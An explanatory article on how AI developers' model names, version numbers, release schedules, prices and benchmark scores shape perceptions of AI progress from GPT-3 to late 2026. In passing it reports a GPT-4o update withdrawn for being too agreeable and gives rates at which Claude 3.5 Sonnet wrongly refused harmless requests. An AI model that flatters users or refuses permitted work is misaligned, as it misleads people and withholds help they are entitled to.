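# How intermediate AI model releases and version names shape perceptions of AI progress

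## How AI models are trained, released and scored

A large language model is a program that generates text, computer code and other output by predicting what comes next, one piece at a time. Two leading developers are OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. Both companies choose the names, version numbers and release dates of the models they sell, which have included GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5 from OpenAI and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic.

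Most people learn about progress in AI from these releases, so they see it in steps. The size of a step depends on how long the company waited as well as on how much the technology improved. After some releases, most prominently GPT-5 in August 2025, commentators argued that progress had slowed sharply or stopped. Judging such a claim takes some knowledge of how companies build and release models and how people measure the results.

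### Training

Pre-training is the first stage and usually the largest. The developer gathers a very large collection of text and splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A neural network assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens before it. An algorithm compares this prediction with the token that follows and slightly adjusts the network's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the right token becomes more probable. Over the whole collection, training lowers the average of −log p(next token | previous tokens), which falls as the predictions improve. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal about facts, grammar and code but mostly continues whatever text it receives, so it may respond to a question with more questions.

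Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a model's final training run, excluding earlier experiments. For pre-training, researchers usually estimate it as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so the formula gives about 3 × 10²³ operations. Much larger runs are infrequent because they need far more chips, which the company has to buy or rent well in advance.

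Post-training turns the base model into a product. Developers show it examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several answers, people or an automatic check score them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Post-training teaches a reasoning model to work through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. *Model Release Notes* (OpenAI, 2026) describes it as the start of a series of models that spend more time thinking before responding.

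A company can repeat post-training on the same base model as often as it likes, so it can improve a product without a new pre-training run. OpenAI announced six updates to GPT-4o between August 2024 and April 2025, all under the same name, and withdrew the last within days because the model had become too agreeable. The company wrote that the August update was "not a new frontier-class model" and that it had added good data, removed bad data and tried new research methods. The January 2025 update raised the model's scores in mathematics and science and moved its training-data cutoff from November 2023 to June 2024. OpenAI did not break down the training involved. Adding newer knowledge generally requires further training on new text, so post-training in the strict sense may not explain all of that gain.

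Companies can also give the same model a new name, or change a product without renaming it. OpenAI's o3-pro, released in June 2025, used the same underlying model as o3 but thought for longer. In early 2026 OpenAI shortened and then partly restored the thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking without changing its name. *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Xiaomi replaced its MiMo-V2.6-Pro with a less repetitive version in September 2026 and kept the name. A version number is therefore weak evidence about training, and a new one may or may not mean a new pre-training run.

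The two stages of training do not always advance together. In February 2025, OpenAI presented GPT-4.5 as its largest model and a step forward in scaling up pre-training, but it was not a reasoning model. Seven weeks later, the company called o3 its most powerful reasoning model. Anyone judging OpenAI's progress in April 2025 would have reached a different conclusion depending on which of the two models they tried.

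### What a release consists of

The visible part of a model release is an announcement, normally with a table of test scores. The developer also makes several less visible decisions that determine who can use the model and on what terms.

A company can offer a model in its own app or through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model for a fee per token. When Anthropic launched Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, it made the model free on its website and iPhone app, with higher usage limits for subscribers, and also offered it through the API. Many later launches have been narrower. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra first to a limited set of organisations on 3 September 2026. *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* (Hall, 2026) reports that the model began to reach Business customers and people paying $100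 or $200 a month a day later, while $20 subscribers were still waiting. OpenAI announced GPT-6 "for everyone" on 7 October, almost five weeks after the launch. Anthropic goes further and sells one level of capability under two names. Claude Fable 5.2 is open to paying customers in general, with safeguards that restrict its use in fields such as cybersecurity and biology, while Claude Mythos 5.2 is available only to organisations the company has verified.

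Developers also choose a model's price, and a lower price can be a form of progress that the version number doesn't show. Anthropic said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, priced at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, outperformed the larger Claude 3 Opus at the speed and cost of its mid-tier model. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol 26 days after GPT-6 Astra and advertised it as close to Astra's level at a fifth of the token price. A release like Sol adds little or nothing to the best available performance, but it can make similar performance available to many more people.

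The default model, the one a user gets without choosing, probably affects public impressions more than the best model does. When o1-preview came out, subscribers had to select it from a menu and could send it 30 messages a week, and free users did not have access. OpenAI instead made GPT-5 the default for everyone who logged in, as a single system that determined automatically when to reason at length. Wu and colleagues point out that a company's most capable model, its recommended default and its newest cheaper model need not be the same. On 1 October 2026, Anthropic's were Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, respectively.

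Companies also withdraw old models. OpenAI removed GPT-4o and the original GPT-5 from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, six months after GPT-5's release. Developers could still use GPT-4o through the API. OpenAI then removed GPT-5.1 in March, four months after its release. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) list the retirement of the Claude 3.5 Sonnet models in October 2025 and of Claude 3 Opus in January 2026. Once a model is withdrawn, ordinary users can compare its successor only with their memory of it.

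### Benchmarks and saturation

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, so people can compare models without using them side by side. SWE-bench Verified, for instance, consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. The model receives the project's code and a description of the problem, and it solves the problem if its changes to the code pass tests it has not seen. The score is the percentage of problems solved.

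Benchmarks become less informative over time. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reports that the leading system had reached 97% on SWE-bench Verified by 1 September 2026. At that level the benchmark is saturated, meaning that scores are so close to the maximum that it can no longer show large gains. If one model fails 3% of tasks and the next fails 1%, the newer model makes a third as many errors, but its score rises by only two percentage points. Benchmarks can also be contaminated, which means that test questions or their solutions appear in the training data, so a high score partly reflects memorization. OpenAI gave contamination as its reason when it stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended a harder successor.

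The pattern has since spread to tests that were meant to stay difficult. In the GPT-6 Astra announcement, which Hall quotes, OpenAI reported that the model scored 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. OpenAI also reported 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar puzzle environments.

How big an improvement looks therefore depends on how far the earlier score was below the maximum. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives scores for that model and for Fable 5.1, released ten weeks earlier. On part of OSWorld 2.1, which tests how well a model operates a computer, the score rose from 83.5% to 89.3%, out of a possible rise of 16.5 points. On the Remote Labor Index, which uses freelance work projects, the score rose from 17.9% to 41.3%.

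Two measures avoid some of this difficulty. One is the time horizon, from the evaluation organisation METR, which is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, not the time the model takes. At the 50% rate, a model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

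The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks to estimate model capability on a single scale. The scale has no maximum, so scores can keep rising after individual benchmarks saturate, as long as harder ones are added.

### Releases from GPT-3 to late 2026

The table lists the two companies' main general-purpose models and omits most small and specialised versions. Each date is when a model was announced or when customers first got access to it. GPT-3's date is when the paper describing it was published, two weeks before OpenAI opened its API. OpenAI's 2026 dates come mainly from its *Changelog* (2026), which records when models became available through the API. Claude 3's date matches the *Timeline of Claude*. GPT-6.2's date comes from endoflife.date, but Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) puts it a day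 later.

| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2020 | GPT-3 | |
| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 | |
| 6 November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | |
| 4 March 2024 | | Claude 3 |
| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o | |
| 20 June 2024 | | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| 12 September 2024 | o1-preview | |
| 22 October 2024 | | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) |
| 5 December 2024 | o1 | |
| 24 February 2025 | | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| 27 February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | |
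| 16 April 2025 | o3 | |
| 22 May 2025 | | Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| 5 August 2025 | | Claude Opus 4.1 |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | |
| 29 September 2025 | | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| 12 November 2025 | GPT-5.1 | |
| 24 November 2025 | | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| 17 February 2026 | | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| 3 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | |
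| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | |
| 7 April 2026 | | Claude Mythos Preview |
| 16 April 2026 | | Claude Opus 4.7 |
| 24 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 (API) | |
| 28 May 2026 | | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| 9 June 2026 | | Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5 |
| 30 June 2026 | | Claude Sonnet 5 |
| 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | |
| 24 July 2026 | | Claude Opus 5 |
| 1 September 2026 | | Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Mythos 5.1 |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | |
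| 22 September 2026 | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| 28 September 2026 | | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| 29 September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol | |
| 26 October 2026 | GPT-6.1 Terra | |
| 9 November 2026 | | Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Mythos 5.2 |
| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | |

OpenAI released GPT-5 almost 29 months after GPT-4, with GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, o1, GPT-4.5 and o3 in between. On the day GPT-5 came out, AP News compared it with GPT-4, released in March 2023, and described it as a closely watched sign of whether the technology was advancing quickly or reaching a plateau (*OpenAI launches GPT-5, a potential barometer for whether AI hype is justified*, 2025). A subscriber who had used o3 all summer was comparing GPT-5 with a much more recent model. How much does the public's sense of progress depend on what models can do, and how much on when companies release them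 and what they call them?

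## How companies decide what to call a model

OpenAI's early version numbers followed its pre-training runs. GPT-2, from 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-3, a year later, had more than 100 times as many. OpenAI kept the size of GPT-4 secret, but it also came from a new and much larger run. Outside observers derived a rule of thumb from this history that an increase of 1 in the version number meant roughly 100 times as much training compute, and an increase of 0.5 meant roughly 10 times as much.

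Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, explained in a June 2025 podcast interview why this no longer worked. Versions "used to be much clearer", he said, because the company would train a big model, release it and then train the next one (The Decoder, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-5 is "probably coming sometime this summer"*, 2025). Now that post-training can continue after a model's release, no single event marks the start of a new version. OpenAI was discussing whether to "turn up the big number on new models" or to keep updating a model under one name, as it had with GPT-4o. The interviewer, former OpenAI employee Andrew Mayne, asked whether he would be able to tell GPT-5 from a really good GPT-4.5. Altman answered "Not necessarily", and said the company could keep iterating on 4.5, or "at some point you could call it five".

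Altman had a reason to play down the number, since GPT-5 was two months away and expectations were already high. But his account fits OpenAI's conduct, as the company had already updated GPT-4o repeatedly without renaming it.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given a more detailed explanation on the Lex Fridman Podcast in November 2024 (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*). He said naming was fairly easy when pre-training made up most of the work, because a company could plan models of several sizes, train them together and give the whole family one number. Anthropic did this with Claude 3 in March 2024 and named the sizes after works of different lengths. Haiku was small, fast and cheap, Sonnet was in the middle, and Opus was the largest and most capable. Each new generation was meant to perform better at a given size and price, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did.

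Amodei describes several problems with this scheme. Some sizes take much longer to train than others, so the models in a family don't arrive together. Better training methods can also quickly produce an improved model of the same size and shape, which the scheme has no obvious name for. Finally, models differ in speed, price and skill, so a company can't always rank them from worst to best. The Claude 3.5 models were released at different times, with Sonnet in June 2024 and Haiku that autumn. Amodei said in the interview that Anthropic still planned a Claude 3.5 Opus, but the next Opus it released was Claude Opus 4, in May 2025.

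### Claude "3.6" and the o-series

The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024 is a clear case of a company improving a model substantially without renaming it. Anthropic distinguished it from the June version only by date, and many users began calling it 3.6. Anthropic kept the name even though, as Amodei told Lex Fridman, the model's gains in programming came from "across the board", including both pre-training and post-training.

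Fridman complained that the shared name made the two models hard to discuss, and Amodei agreed that "we should have had a better name". Amodei also argued that models are unlike ordinary software, where a developer can call one version 3.7 and the next 3.8. Three months later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, skipping 3.6, probably because users had already given that number to the October model. Someone who followed only the official names would have seen no new Sonnet for eight months, from June 2024 to February 2025.

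OpenAI took the opposite approach with its reasoning models. When it announced o1-preview in September 2024, it said it was "resetting the counter back to 1" because the model represented a new level of capability. The next model was o3, skipping o2, which is the name of a telecommunications brand. For almost a year OpenAI numbered its GPT and reasoning models separately, and the numbers stopped indicating even the order of release. GPT-4.1 came out in April 2025, after GPT-4.5. Two days later OpenAI released o3 together with o4-mini, a smaller and cheaper model with a higher number.

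The restart also made OpenAI's progress harder to follow through GPT version numbers. Much of its progress in reasoning between GPT-4 and GPT-5 appeared under names without "GPT", so a person waiting for GPT-5 could easily have mistaken o1 and o3 for a side project.

### Orion and the name GPT-4.5

OpenAI's most disputed naming decision concerns a model known internally as Orion. In May 2024, Romain Huet, an OpenAI manager, showed a slide at a conference in Paris with a "GPT-3 era", a "GPT-4 era" and, by the end of the year, "GPT-Next". Tom's Guide's *Is OpenAI scrapping GPT-5?* (2024) suggested, based on the label, that the company might be moving away from the GPT-5 name. In December 2024, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was developing GPT-5 under the code name Orion and that the project was behind schedule. In February 2025, Altman announced that OpenAI would release Orion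 as GPT-4.5 and that GPT-5 would instead be a system combining the GPT models with the reasoning models.

Some commentators concluded that OpenAI had intended Orion to be GPT-5 and lowered the number when the results disappointed. They cite the press reports and the timing, since a large new model at the end of 2024 would have fitted the usual interval between whole-number versions. Others reply that OpenAI kept to its convention, because GPT-4.5 had about ten times the training compute of GPT-4 and, under the old rule of thumb, a tenfold increase raises the version number by half.

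The compute figure does not settle the question, because it describes only the model that OpenAI finished. The company may have planned a larger run and stopped early or had technical trouble. Both accounts could also be true, since a project can start as GPT-5 and produce a result that suits a lower number. The Journal's report makes it likely that at least some people at OpenAI thought of Orion as GPT-5 in 2024. It is much less certain that disappointment led to the change, and outsiders would need to know the planned size of the run to judge that.

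Whatever the reason, the decision left the name GPT-5 free and put more pressure on the release that would use it. On the day GPT-5 launched, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued in Interconnects' *GPT-5 and the arc of progress* (2025) that the release needed to make a big impression because OpenAI had waited a long time and had already used the name GPT-4.5.

### GPT-5 as a family with a router

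OpenAI applied the name GPT-5 to several models at once. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the technical document that accompanied the launch, describes a fast model that answers most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones and a router that decides which model handles each request. The router bases this decision on the type of conversation, the difficulty of the question, the need for tools and explicit instructions such as "think hard about this". OpenAI trains it continuously on data about when users switch models, which responses they prefer and how often the answers are correct. Once a user reaches a usage limit, smaller versions take over.

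The system card pairs each model with the one it succeeded:

| Earlier model | GPT-5 successor | Role |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | gpt-5-main | Fast answers |
| GPT-4o-mini | gpt-5-main-mini | Smaller fast model |
| o3 | gpt-5-thinking | Reasoning |
| o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini | Smaller reasoning model |
| GPT-4.1-nano | gpt-5-thinking-nano | Smallest reasoning model, for developers |
| o3-pro | gpt-5-thinking-pro | gpt-5-thinking with more computation per answer |

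The table of predecessors in the GPT-5 system card omits GPT-4.5, the model numbered closest to 5. It shows one line of models descending from GPT-4o and another from o3, so the name GPT-5 mainly marked the point at which OpenAI merged its two numbering series. This product decision did not require a larger pre-training run than the last one, and the system card does not mention such a run.

The name "GPT-5" also meant different things in ChatGPT and the API. In ChatGPT, it referred to the whole system, including the router. In the API, developers called a reasoning model directly and chose its size. The models under that name were evidently not all trained on the same data. The software developer Simon Willison noted that the full GPT-5 model had a knowledge cutoff of 30 September 2024, four months later than the mini and nano versions.

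Lambert preferred to call GPT-5 a system because two similar questions could go to models with different parameters. This routing made users' impressions hard to compare, since one user might have tried mostly the fast model and another mostly the reasoning model, and both would have called it "GPT-5".

### Numbers and tiers in 2026

OpenAI had said it planned to merge the fast and reasoning models into one "in the near future". For several releases it instead kept them separate and added a word to the version number, as in GPT-5.2 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Thinking. Models with the same number could also come out at different times. GPT-5.3-Codex, for programmers, came out in February 2026, and GPT-5.3 Instant, for ChatGPT users, came out in March, two days before GPT-5.4.

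OpenAI introduced an explicit naming system with GPT-5.6. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the number shows a model's generation, while Sol, Terra and Luna name three "durable capability tiers" that OpenAI can update on separate schedules. Sol was the flagship, Terra the balanced model for everyday work and Luna the fast, cheap model. The system resembles Anthropic's scheme of a number with Haiku, Sonnet or Opus, and it addresses one of Amodei's complaints because the company can release each size when it is ready.

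The tiers were less durable than the announcement suggested. Ten weeks later OpenAI added a tier above Sol, called Astra, and Sol stopped being the flagship. By November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* described Sol as the company's model for everyday work, which had been Terra's role in June. The numbering in OpenAI's list of releases also has gaps, with Terra going from 5.6 to 6.1 and Astra from 6 to 6.2.

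Companies also use "generation" loosely. OpenAI called GPT-5.6 Sol "a next-generation model" in its June announcement, although only the decimal in the version number had changed. In September it used the title "A new generation of intelligence" for GPT-6 Astra, which received a new whole number. OpenAI seems to have chosen that number late. *GPT 6*, a page on the website LifeArchitect.ai, includes a 1 August report by The Information that Altman had already demonstrated Astra to officials in Washington, but that OpenAI had not decided whether to call it GPT-6 or a further GPT-5 model such as GPT-5.7. If the report is correct, the company had a working model about five weeks before release and could have sold it under either number.

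It is hard to know why OpenAI gave Astra a new whole number. The company said that Astra combined years of research and "big bets" in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, which is a technical reason. There was also a marketing reason. Franzen (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, recalls that the company's president used the Astra launch to declare an "AGI era" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can). That would have sounded odd if the model had been called GPT-5.7.

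Anthropic has recently also used names to distinguish products that differ in their safeguards rather than their training. In June 2026 the company launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it described as the same underlying model at the same price. The later 5.2 versions also differ in their safeguards. Spokes Wiki's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic announcement)* points out that the names are close in meaning, since *fabula* is Latin and *mythos* Greek for a story. Fable 5 has classifiers, separate AI systems that watch for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. At launch, when a classifier detected such a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user was notified.

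Anthropic reported that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no such switch, and that in those sessions Fable performed essentially as well as Mythos. But a biologist might have been switched to the older model for most of their work, because Anthropic had deliberately made the biology filter very broad. Two customers who paid for Fable 5 could therefore form different opinions of it for reasons unrelated to the underlying model's ability.

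The number 5 in Mythos 5 was also a choice, since there had been no Mythos 1 to 4, only an unnumbered Claude Mythos Preview in April. Anthropic expected users to find Mythos 5 "comparable to, or somewhat stronger than" the preview in most cases, so the larger change was in price, which fell by more than half. Fable 5 gave general customers their first access to this class of model.

### What a buyer can infer from a name

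A buyer can infer very little about training compute from a model's name. GPT-5 had a higher number than GPT-4.5 but, by Epoch AI's estimate, used less training compute. A decimal step may also involve a new training run. Tosea, a software company, describes GPT-5.5 as fully retrained. The old association between newer models and more training compute returned with Astra, at least for one release. MindStudio, another software vendor, reports that OpenAI called Astra's training run the company's largest so far.

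Names are more useful as a guide to capability within a single tier. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna both improved on their 5.6 predecessors in benchmarks, according to Franzen. The number can mislead across tiers, since OpenAI placed GPT-6.1 Sol slightly below GPT-6 Astra. A new whole number also does not represent a fixed amount of improvement. In OpenAI's own results, GPT-6 Astra scored 64.6% on Terminal-Bench Science, a set of scientific computing tasks, against 22.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the two models scored almost the same, 61.2 and 60.9, on the Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks and is produced by the testing company Artificial Analysis.

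Even a complete name may refer to more than one model. According to a footnote in the Astra announcement, the GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT's ordinary chat differed slightly from the one in the API. The announcement's scores are for the API version.

Tier names indicate relative size within a generation, and size can matter more than the version number. The GPT-5 system card includes results on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, without web access. The full reasoning model answered 55% correctly, the mini version 22%, the nano version 11% and the older GPT-4o 44%. Someone who replaced GPT-4o with the smallest GPT-5 model would have received far fewer correct answers on this kind of question despite the higher version number, although the small model was built for speed and low cost rather than factual recall. Absolute size remains unknown because OpenAI's announcements of GPT-5.6 and GPT-6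 Astra and Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5 give no parameter counts.

Price is the least stable of these properties. OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Luna in June 2026 at $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that three weeks after the general launch in July, the company cut Luna's price by about 80%, to $0.20 and $1.20, and Terra's by 20%, without changing either name. GPT-6 Luna followed in September at $0.10 and $0.50. Most of Luna's price drop thus happened within version 5.6, where a person comparing releases by name would not have looked for it.

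Token prices are a rough guide to what a customer pays, because models use different numbers of tokens for the same work. By September, Astra cost two and a half times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol. MindStudio cites an Artificial Analysis estimate that Astra cost only about 75% more per task when both models used their maximum reasoning settings.

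## What the releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 added

Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, OpenAI and Anthropic improved their models in two broad ways. New models could solve problems that earlier ones got wrong, and they also worked faster, cost less, or accepted longer documents, images and speech. Most releases did some of both, but the two kinds of improvement often reached different people.

The table gives API prices at launch and scores on two benchmarks. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, and SWE-bench Verified is the set of software problems described earlier.

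| Model | Release | Price per million tokens (input / output) | GPQA Diamond | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $30 / $60 | 35.7% | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | $10 / $30 | – | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | $15 / $75 | 50.4% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | $5 / $15 | 53.6% | 33.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | $3 / $15 | 59.4% | 33.4% |
| o1 | September 2024 (preview) | $15 / $60 | 77.3% | 41.0% |
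| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | October 2024 | $3 / $15 | 65.0% | 49.0% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | $75 / $150 | 71.4% | 38.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | $2 / $8 | 66.3% | 54.6% |
| o3 | April 2025 | $10 / $40 | 83.3% | 69.1% |

The scores are only roughly comparable. The companies published some of them months after the model came out, GPT-4o's SWE-bench score is for its November 2024 update, and o1's scores are for the full model rather than the preview. Each company also used its own test set-up, which can change scores a great deal. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) reports a score of 61.0% on SWE-bench Verified for the small reasoning model o3-mini, but OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, published less than seven weeks later, reports 49.3% for the same model.

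### GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o

OpenAI called GPT-4 Turbo "more capable" than GPT-4, but its announcement contained no benchmark scores for the model. The measurable improvements were in price and the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. GPT-4 Turbo's window held 128,000 tokens, or more than 300 pages, compared with 8,000 for standard GPT-4. OpenAI also sold a version of GPT-4 with a 32,000-token window at twice the standard price. Developers who had needed that version could pay a sixth as much for input with GPT-4 Turbo.

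GPT-4 Turbo was trained on data up to April 2023, accepted images through the API and could return answers in a fixed format that other software can read. Programmers gained most from these changes. An ordinary ChatGPT user would probably have noticed only the more recent information and the ability to handle longer documents.

Claude 3 Opus was clearly more capable than GPT-4. Besides the GPQA result, Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* reports that Opus scored 84.9% on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming tasks, against 67.0% for GPT-4. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, Opus led by only 0.4 points. Willison (2024), in *The new Claude 3 model family from Anthropic*, called the release "a really big deal" because no other model had consistently beaten GPT-4 in the year since GPT-4 came out.

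However, Anthropic had compared Opus with the original GPT-4, and acknowledged in a footnote that researchers had reported higher scores for a newer GPT-4 Turbo. Opus output also cost two and a half times as much as GPT-4 Turbo output. Opus accepted images and up to 200,000 tokens of text, so someone with difficult scientific questions or long documents had good reason to try it. But people needed a subscription to use it in the Claude app, where the free version ran on the smaller Claude 3 Sonnet, which scored 40.4% on GPQA Diamond.

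OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) describes GPT-4o as matching GPT-4 Turbo on English text and code. Almost everything else improved. GPT-4o was twice as fast and half the price through the API. It also split text in many languages into fewer tokens. A sample passage in Gujarati went from 145 tokens to 33, so with the lower price it cost about a ninth as much to process. The English version went only from 27 to 24.

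OpenAI also changed how ChatGPT handled speech. Previously, one model transcribed the user's words, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote a reply, and a third model read it aloud. With GPT-4 this took 5.4 seconds on average, and the transcription lost the user's tone of voice. GPT-4o processed sound directly and could reply in about a third of a second. Ordinary users would easily notice this change, but it wasn't available at launch, when OpenAI released only text and image input. The company planned to give subscribers an early version of the new voice mode in the following weeks.

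Free ChatGPT users gained the most from the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. They had been using GPT-3.5, which scores 48.1% on HumanEval in Anthropic's Claude 3 comparison. Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum*, from October 2024, lists GPT-4o at 90.2%. Subscribers who already had GPT-4 Turbo and wrote in English got a faster model of about the same ability.

### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its update

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, combined both kinds of gain. It was twice as fast as Claude 3 Opus and cost a fifth as much. On an internal Anthropic test in which a model fixes a bug or adds a feature to an existing software project, Sonnet solved 64% of problems and Opus solved 38%. Sonnet was also free to use, so people without a subscription got a better model than subscribers had been using until then.

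On the same day, Anthropic launched Artifacts, a window beside the conversation where users could see and edit the code, documents or web designs that Claude produced. Many users must have noticed this more easily than the higher scores, although it was a change to the app rather than the model.

The October 2024 update to Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept the price and speed of the June version. Its largest gain was in programming, where its score on SWE-bench Verified rose by 15.6 points, compared with a 0.1-point rise on MMLU. According to Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024), its SWE-bench Verified score was higher than that of every other publicly available model, including o1-preview.

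The updated model could also operate a computer by looking at screenshots, moving the cursor and typing. On OSWorld, a test of such tasks, it succeeded 14.9% of the time, or 22.0% when allowed more steps. The next-best system scored 7.8%, and people score about 72%. Anthropic described this ability as experimental and error-prone and offered it only through the API, so programmers were the first to try it.

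In a sample of real conversations, the updated Sonnet wrongly refused 5.3% of harmless requests, down from 11.0%. This change was less publicised but may have mattered more to ordinary users. However, wrongful refusals rose from 1.7% to 4.3% on a second test, and the model also refused fewer of the requests it should have refused.

### o1

OpenAI's o1 was slower and more expensive than GPT-4o but much better at hard problems. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) includes results on AIME, a 15-question mathematics exam for the strongest American high school students. GPT-4o answered 9.3% of the questions correctly, o1-preview 44.6% and the full o1 74.4%. In simulated programming contests, GPT-4o reached the 11th percentile of human competitors, o1-preview the 62nd and o1 the 89th.

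OpenAI released only o1-preview in September, so customers had to wait until December for o1, the model with the best scores in the announcement. It was also expensive. In February 2025, o1 cost six times as much as GPT-4o, which Willison (2025), in *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*, listed at $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens.

Whether o1 was worth its extra cost depended on the task. On MMLU, it scored only a few points above GPT-4o's 88.0%. In blind comparisons, OpenAI's evaluators preferred o1-preview by a wide margin for mathematics, programming and data analysis. *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought* notes that they preferred GPT-4o for personal writing.

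People who tested o1 on difficult puzzles quickly saw the difference. In *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability*, the reviewer for the newsletter Understanding AI found it "surprisingly difficult to craft puzzles that o1 couldn't solve". In August 2025, the newsletter still considered o1 a more dramatic improvement than GPT-4.5 or GPT-5.

### GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1 and o3

GPT-4.5 was better than GPT-4o at factual knowledge and conversation. It scored 62.5% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, against 38.2% for GPT-4o. OpenAI's testers preferred its answers to GPT-4o's for 57% to 63% of queries, depending on the category. It was much weaker than the reasoning models at mathematics, scoring 36.7% on AIME against 87.3% for o3-mini.

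Ordinary users could have noticed these gains, but few had the chance. GPT-4.5 cost thirty times as much as GPT-4o for input, and OpenAI at first offered it in ChatGPT only to people paying $200 a month. The company presented it as a research preview, not a replacement for GPT-4o. In April it announced it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from the API in July.

GPT-4.5 may have had better factual recall than GPT-5, whose full reasoning model scored 55% on SimpleQA. The comparison is uncertain because GPT-4o's score differs between the GPT-5 system card and the GPT-4.5 announcement.

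OpenAI designed GPT-4.1 for programmers and released it only through the API. Its context window held a million tokens, about eight times as many as GPT-4o's. It solved 54.6% of the SWE-bench problems that OpenAI could run, or 52.1% if the 23 excluded problems are counted as failures. In OpenAI's internal tests, 2% of its code edits were unrequested, down from 9% with GPT-4o. A typical query cost 26% less than with GPT-4o.

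GPT-4.1 did not lead the field in programming. The Decoder noted that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, already on sale, reportedly scored 70% on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI had been gradually adding some of GPT-4.1's improvements to GPT-4o, so ChatGPT users got them without a new model name to show that anything had changed.

Two days later, OpenAI released o3, which was more capable and cheaper than o1. Beebom reports that o3 scored 69.1% on SWE-bench Verified and about 20% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions written by experts. External experts working with OpenAI found that o3 made 20% fewer major errors than o1 on difficult real-world tasks, especially in programming, consulting and creative work. TechTalks' *What to know about o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI’s new reasoning models* (2025) adds that o3 replaced o1 in ChatGPT and cost 33% less to run.

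Subscribers were most likely to notice that o3 could use tools while it reasoned. It could search the web, read the results and search again, run a calculation in Python, or crop a photograph to examine part of it. Willison (2025), in *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini*, quotes OpenAI's statement that its reasoning models could, for the first time, combine every tool in ChatGPT. Subscribers who never asked hard mathematics questions could still benefit from this, for example when comparing insurance policies.

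### What users had before GPT-5

By August 2025, customers had already used much of what OpenAI advertised in GPT-5. In *GPT‑5 and the new era of work* (2025), OpenAI itself presented the model as uniting and exceeding its earlier advances, including GPT-4o, the o-series, agents and advanced mathematics.

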